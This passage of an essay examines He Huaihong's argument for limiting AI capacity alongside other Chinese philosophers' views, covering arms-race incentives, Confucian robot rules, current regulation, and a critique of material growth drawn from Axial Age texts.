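Whether the reasoning holds depends on how dangerous the machine is. Suppose two states are holding back and one considers racing. If it keeps control of its machine, it gains an advantage worth *W*. If it loses control, which happens with probability *p*, it suffers a loss of *L*. Racing is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* must be less than *W*/(*W* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, the threshold is 10%. A government that puts the risk at 5% will race, while one that puts it at 20% has a selfish reason to hold back even without a treaty.

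Rivalry therefore does not rule out restraint, but it makes restraint depend on what governments believe about the risk and about each other. A state that expects its rival to race anyway has more reason to race too, because it would then lose something by holding back.

Some prominent people in China take the risk seriously. MIRI notes that Zeng signed a call to pause giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk. In an article headlined "Better slow than sorry", China Daily argued that developers should not lower safety guardrails merely because they might reduce a model's abilities. These statements are evidence against the assumption that China would never accept limits, though they don't bind any company or government.

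National regulation, which He Huaihong recommends for genetic engineering, cannot bind a foreign rival either. Zhao's answer is the "Tianxia" (all-under-heaven) system, in which, according to the Berggruen Institute, a global power would restrain high-risk actions. Such a power could enforce limits, but states that will not agree to a treaty on AI are unlikely to accept a world authority, so a narrower agreement with inspections is more realistic.

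Limits would also mean losing some benefits, and how much is lost depends on which benefits need general machines. In Hou's survey, Chen argues that companies already struggle to find people for simple, mechanical work, which he thinks goes against human nature, and that using AI for it has become unavoidable. Specialized machines can do much of that work, but they are a poorer substitute for general ones in research that crosses several fields, where a general system may find connections that a narrow one would miss.

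Wang suggests that a future super AI could help solve the problem of which values to give AI. But people would need to know that its values were good before they could trust its advice. A less capable system whose reasoning they could check would be a safer assistant, and limits on AI would still allow one.

### Would a restricted machine still be intelligent?

Fang Xudong (2020) argues that tight limits defeat the purpose of building AI. Fang was writing against Liu, not He Huaihong, but his argument applies to any proposal to curb a machine's independence.

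Liu gives robots three rules, based on the Confucian virtues of loyalty, reciprocity and humanity:

1. A robot must fulfil its assigned role.
2. It must not act in the way people would find most unpleasant if it has another option.
3. It must help people who are trying to improve morally and refuse to assist in wrongdoing, as long as this does not break the other two rules.

A robot driving the trolley would divert it, because that is part of its job, while a robot with any other role would do nothing. Liu thinks people will want robots to choose inaction when acting and not acting would both cause harm. Fang replies, in Hou's summary, that a robot which must never act on its own judgment can have only a very low level of intelligence and would be a mere machine.

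This is partly a dispute over the word "intelligent". A restricted program that finds tumours doctors miss is useful to patients whether or not it counts as intelligent. Fang also links intelligence to independence too quickly, since a brilliant adviser may have no power to decide anything. But he is right that many complicated jobs require discretion, and an agent that must ask permission at every step may take more effort to supervise than it saves.

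His other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that a robot that puts its role first may become morally indifferent. Mencius says that anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well will feel alarm and compassion, but a delivery robot following Liu's rules might drive past because rescuing children is not its job. He Huaihong would be unlikely to accept this, since he counts helping people in danger as a basic duty. Stopping to call for help is roughly the minimum he expects of a stranger, and designers could make every such robot do so without giving it general independence.

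Wu Tongli (2020), another of Liu's critics, thinks an AI that can assess situations for itself and adjust its rules has real autonomy and deserves recognition as a moral agent. If so, restricting such an AI once it exists might wrong it, which is a reason to set the limits before building it.

Yang was not responding to He Huaihong, but he would reverse the order of priority. Yang told Xinmin Weekly that people should firmly build some basic values into humanoid robots, but should not restrict their capacity to evolve and should leave them some room for unsupervised learning. He rejects the view that a robot is only a tool and would treat it as a "potential other". Liu has moved in a similar direction. Di Toro quotes a 2022 work in which Liu proposes that programmers set up an environment where a machine can learn to act ethically.

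Yang's own warnings make his position hard to maintain. In the same interview, he asked whether the extreme pursuit of a goal might produce a superintelligent agent. If robots can evolve that far, the values set at the start must still hold after changes that the designers did not foresee. The 2026 report by Yang and colleagues adds an ethical contract between people and machines as a safeguard. When a conflict arises, the system suspends the matter and people decide it by discussion. People have the final decision only if the machine actually stops and waits, so the contract depends on a limit on autonomy, even though Yang would leave the machine's other abilities free to grow.

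### Limits in current law

Current regulation mostly governs how people build and use AI and rarely caps what it can do. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review on 2 April 2026, according to *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026). Under the measures, according to an earlier account in *Xinmin Evening News* (2025), reviewers check whether a system is fair, controllable, transparent and traceable, and whether its staff are qualified. Controllability comes closest to He Huaihong's concern, but a very capable system could pass if its developers persuaded the reviewers that they could control it. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into levels of risk, largely by their use, which resembles Du's limits on scope more than his ceiling on intelligence. A law could go further and limit how fast developers may increase their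 models' abilities. This would restrict capacity during development, as He Huaihong's reasoning requires, but it would set no ceiling, so developers could still eventually build a general machine that acts on its own.

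## Material civilization and the human future

In *Does Humanity Still Have a Future?* (人类还有未来吗), He Huaihong considers people's reasons for building machines, which limits on machines do not address. His discussion of AI there is part of a broader criticism of material civilization, a way of life in which people measure success mainly by goods and power over nature. His research plans at the Berggruen Institute covered both desire and high-tech ethics, which are connected if the desire for goods and power leads people to build machines they cannot control.

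The book's title is a question about survival rather than welfare. A country can grow richer every year while making its own end more likely, and income per person would not measure this danger. He Huaihong therefore compares humans with the dinosaurs, since 10,000 years of civilization is too short a trial to count as a success.

### From growth to the machine

A reconstruction of the criticism, in words that are not his, has three steps:

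1. Modern societies treat the growth of goods and comforts as a main purpose, and growth has so far required more energy and more control over nature.
2. People's power over things therefore increases quickly, while their ability to restrain themselves increases slowly.
3. AI adds to that power, and it also starts to take over the decisions through which people could have restrained it.

The historian Jin Guantao makes a parallel case for the first step. In 現代性及其面臨的挑戰 ("Modernity and the challenges it faces"), Jin (2007) recalls *The Limits to Growth*, in which the Club of Rome warned that a finite earth could not support endless economic growth. He defines modern society as one that applies technology to human life without limit and extends the market into every field. Jin thinks people ignored the warning because the pursuit of profit keeps such a society's economy running, so zero growth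 contradicts its basic logic. To Jin, people's acceptance of unlimited growth as legitimate, even when it may destroy the environment they live in, needs explaining.

Jin told his audience during a 39-degree heatwave that the book's prophecy seemed to be coming true. He was half right. The world has not run out of the main industrial metals, because higher prices led people to find new deposits and use substitutes. But carbon dioxide has kept accumulating, because for most of the industrial era nobody paid for releasing it. A loss of control over machines would be more like the carbon problem, since a company gets no warning from rising prices that its next model is too capable.

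World energy use is about thirty times what it was in 1800, for a population about eight times as large, but the second step is easiest to see in weapons. A head of state with nuclear weapons can kill millions of people in an afternoon, whereas a Bronze Age king could kill only those his soldiers could reach. Yet today's leaders are probably about as quick to anger as ancient kings were.

The sociologist Zhao Dingxin (2026) gives a reason to expect this gap to last. In 智人性与加速问题 ("Sapiensity and the problem of acceleration"), he argues that human beings have five basic traits that they cannot give up, just as a tiger cannot live on vegetables. One is that they are small-group animals. Once they settled down, they needed large, complex societies, which strained that nature, and their organizations kept growing. He thinks the current age of acceleration has magnified these strains as never before.

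But self-restraint has also grown. Most countries have abolished slavery, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Much of that progress came through laws, treaties and fear of retaliation, without much change in what people want. The second step is therefore sound only as a claim about relative speed, and institutions might still provide the restraint that character cannot.

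A steam engine multiplied its owner's strength, but the owner still had to decide what to do with it. An AI agent can make some of those decisions itself. If a company tells it to increase sales, nobody in the company may ever ask whether customers have bought enough. The Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes a workshop in Beijing where scholars were uneasy about modern society's belief that endless technological progress can work miracles. They agreed that AI could not yet threaten human existence, but the speed of its development frightened them.

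He Huaihong's criticism of materialism is in tension with his moral theory. Bottom-line ethics leaves people free to love wealth, as the salesman in his Washington talk does. He Huaihong can urge the salesman to want less, but he cannot demand it on behalf of society unless the salesman's way of living endangers other people's lives. So the criticism cannot itself justify restricting machines. The justification has to come from the danger to life, and people who love money have as much reason as anyone else to accept that justification.

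### Back to the Axial Age

He Huaihong's chapter on AI is titled 回到轴心时代思考人工智能, which the Berggruen Institute translates as "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age". It appeared in *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a Chinese volume that grew out of workshops held since late 2017. The institute had asked scientists and philosophers what is changing in human nature, what ethical framework should regulate relations with machines, and which values, if any, machines should learn. In the title of the book's first chapter, Zhao Tingyang warns that the infinite advancement of technology may be a dangerous gamble.

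The German philosopher Karl Jaspers developed the idea of the Axial Age (轴心时代) after the Second World War. He observed that Confucius, Laozi, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers all lived between about 800 and 200 BCE, and that their teachings still shape how people think. According to Vendé, in *Axial Age, China and The Meaning of Transcendence*, several Chinese scholars took up the idea after Jaspers's book was translated, though specialists disagree about whether it fits China. The idea appeals to people partly because it holds that people everywhere are open to something beyond the material world.

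That claim suits an ethicist who relies on what all civilizations share. The thinkers of the period also said much about restraint. The Buddha taught that craving causes suffering. Aristotle held that a household needs only a limited amount of wealth, while the pursuit of money for its own sake has no limit. Mencius said that the best way to nourish the heart is to have few desires.

Some of them discussed machines directly. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, a disciple of Confucius meets a gardener carrying water from a well in a jar, and tells him about a device that can irrigate a hundred plots in a day. The gardener says he knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on ingenious devices develop scheming minds. In the *Daodejing*, Laozi imagines a small country whose people have tools that can do the work of many men but do not use them.

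The gardener's refusal is closer to a capacity limit. Laozi's villagers still have the tools they don't use, so they are safe only as long as they stay contented. That may be good enough for a boat or a cart, but an unused superintelligence would be much less safe, because neighbours might steal it and it might escape.

A story in the *Mozi*, from the same period, shows the limits of moral persuasion once a machine exists. The engineer Gongshu Ban had built scaling ladders for the king of Chu, who planned to attack a weaker state. The philosopher Mozi walked for ten days to argue against the war. The king admitted that Mozi was right but said he had the ladders now and would attack. Mozi and the engineer then fought a mock siege. The king gave up only after Mozi had defeated nine methods of attack and revealed that 300 of his followers were already on the city's walls with his defensive equipment.

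The king already had good moral advice, and he ignored it because he had the ladders. If the Axial Age has a lesson for AI, this may be a better one than the gardener's, since it favours preventing the ladders from being built rather than reasoning with their owner. The period's wider history supports this lesson. China's great teachers of restraint lived among states that were arming against each other, and Qin won the contest in 221 BCE after organizing its whole population for farming and war.

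The Berggruen Institute's magazine issue *Noema VII* (2026) explores the possibility that AI, synthetic biology and genetic engineering are bringing about a new Axial Age. Its premise is that trust in inherited faiths is declining and that humanity must return to first principles. This is riskier than going back to old teachings if agreement on new principles takes as long as it did in the first Axial Age. He Huaihong's proposal does not require a new philosophy. His short list of prohibitions is already old and widely accepted, and the difficulty is getting governments to apply it to machines.

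### Why other Chinese philosophers are calmer

Song, the editor of *Intelligence and Wisdom*, draws a different lesson from the same ancient traditions. She thinks they help explain why the reaction to AI has been calmer in China. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put human beings at the top of the universe. In the *I Ching*, humans form a trinity with heaven and earth, and Buddhists regard people as one kind of sentient being among many. Someone who never thought humanity supreme has less reason to feel threatened when a more intelligent being appears. The traditions also treat change as normal, and Buddhists add that the world people perceive is impermanent.

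Her account is an editor's interpretation of what philosophers wrote and said, not a measure of public opinion. Her observation that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China also weakens it. If she is right about that, ancient non-anthropocentrism may better explain the calm of scholars who study it than the calm of everyone else. Many Chinese people have seen new technology and higher incomes arrive together in their lifetimes, which would be reason enough to welcome more technology.

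Many of her philosophers, however, worry that data manipulation and automation will reduce human autonomy and leave life without a purpose, and others object to tampering with the human genome. She finds Confucians the most alarmed, because robots that look after old people threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests. He Huaihong shares the concern about the genome, but robots alarm him for a different reason from most Confucians. He gives priority to preventing the worst, and a machine beyond control could harm everybody, not just a family in which a robot has taken over a son's duties.

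His view of nature is closer to the outlook Song describes, since his third guideline asks people to coexist with all things. He could hold this view and still be wary of machines. Song points out that AI is not a natural development, so a person who values unity with nature may want to guide it and sometimes suppress it. She adds that many philosophers in China advocate this. The same tradition can thus support either Peng Guoxiang's idea of a friendly machine or a case for limits, depending on whether machines count among the "all things" that people should live with.

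He Huaihong's view also overlaps with Song's third theme, self-cultivation. Song reports that many Chinese philosophers suspect humans are the crux of the problem, and she wants people to give up zero-sum competition, wealth maximization and unbridled individualism, which is close to a criticism of material civilization. She presents self-cultivation as an alternative to panic, but it could just as easily increase the alarm, because if safe AI depends on people first becoming more compassionate and less greedy, anyone who doubts that this will happen soon has good reason to worry.

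### What material growth has achieved

The obvious objection to this criticism is that material growth has saved a vast number of lives. Around 1800, about four in ten children died before age five, and today fewer than one in twenty do. Hundreds of millions of people in China have left extreme poverty since the late 1970s. They did so with fertilizer, electricity, factories and vaccines, and few of them would go back. Han expects similar gains from AI and genetic engineering.

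He Huaihong cannot dismiss growth that feeds and heals people, because it serves his own principle of life. His criticism can apply only to growth beyond what those needs require. Costa Ricans live about as long as Americans on less than a quarter of the energy per person, which suggests that long lives do not require the highest levels of consumption. But Costa Rican hospitals use drugs and scanners that richer, more energy-hungry countries developed. A world that had stopped at Costa Rica's level of consumption might have had fewer of them.

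Han's deeper complaint is that the popular view is inconsistent, because people deny that human nature has to change and then despair that AI is overtaking them. Han wants people to take charge of their own evolution, in which he sees cultural and physical change coming together. He Huaihong warns against perfectionist aims in genetic engineering, so he disagrees with Han about changing the body. But Han's charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to He Huaihong, because a society that learned to want less would also have changed, even without genetic editing.

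### Whether desires can change in time

Even if the diagnosis is correct, changing what people want may take too long. The teachings of the Axial Age took centuries to spread, while general AI agents came into wide use within a few years. Desires can change faster than they did in antiquity, especially with help from the law, but a large change can still take two generations. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and little more than a tenth do now, after decades of taxes, warnings and bans.

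He Huaihong's call for legal regulation of genetic engineering suggests that the law could restrict machines before any change in what people want. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, similarly thought that a society needs rules setting out what each person may have, and that these need not wait until everyone is content. In his view, people will always want things, and unlimited wants lead to conflict and then to poverty.

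The weakness of this reply is that laws are made by governments whose voters, officials and companies all want growth. These governments may refuse to pass a strict limit, or may repeal it the first time it harms their interests. Culture therefore affects how long a limit lasts, even if cultural change comes too late to create one.

Zhao Dingxin would not rely on people's desires changing, because he regards the basic human traits as fixed. He proposes preventing social power from becoming too concentrated, an idea he calls utopian but suggests may be the only logically consistent way out. His proposal supports limits on machines, because a company that controlled a superintelligence would hold more power than any organization in history. But enforcing those limits would require an authority strong enough to inspect laboratories everywhere and shut down the ones that break the rules, and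 that authority would be the kind of concentrated power he wants to prevent.
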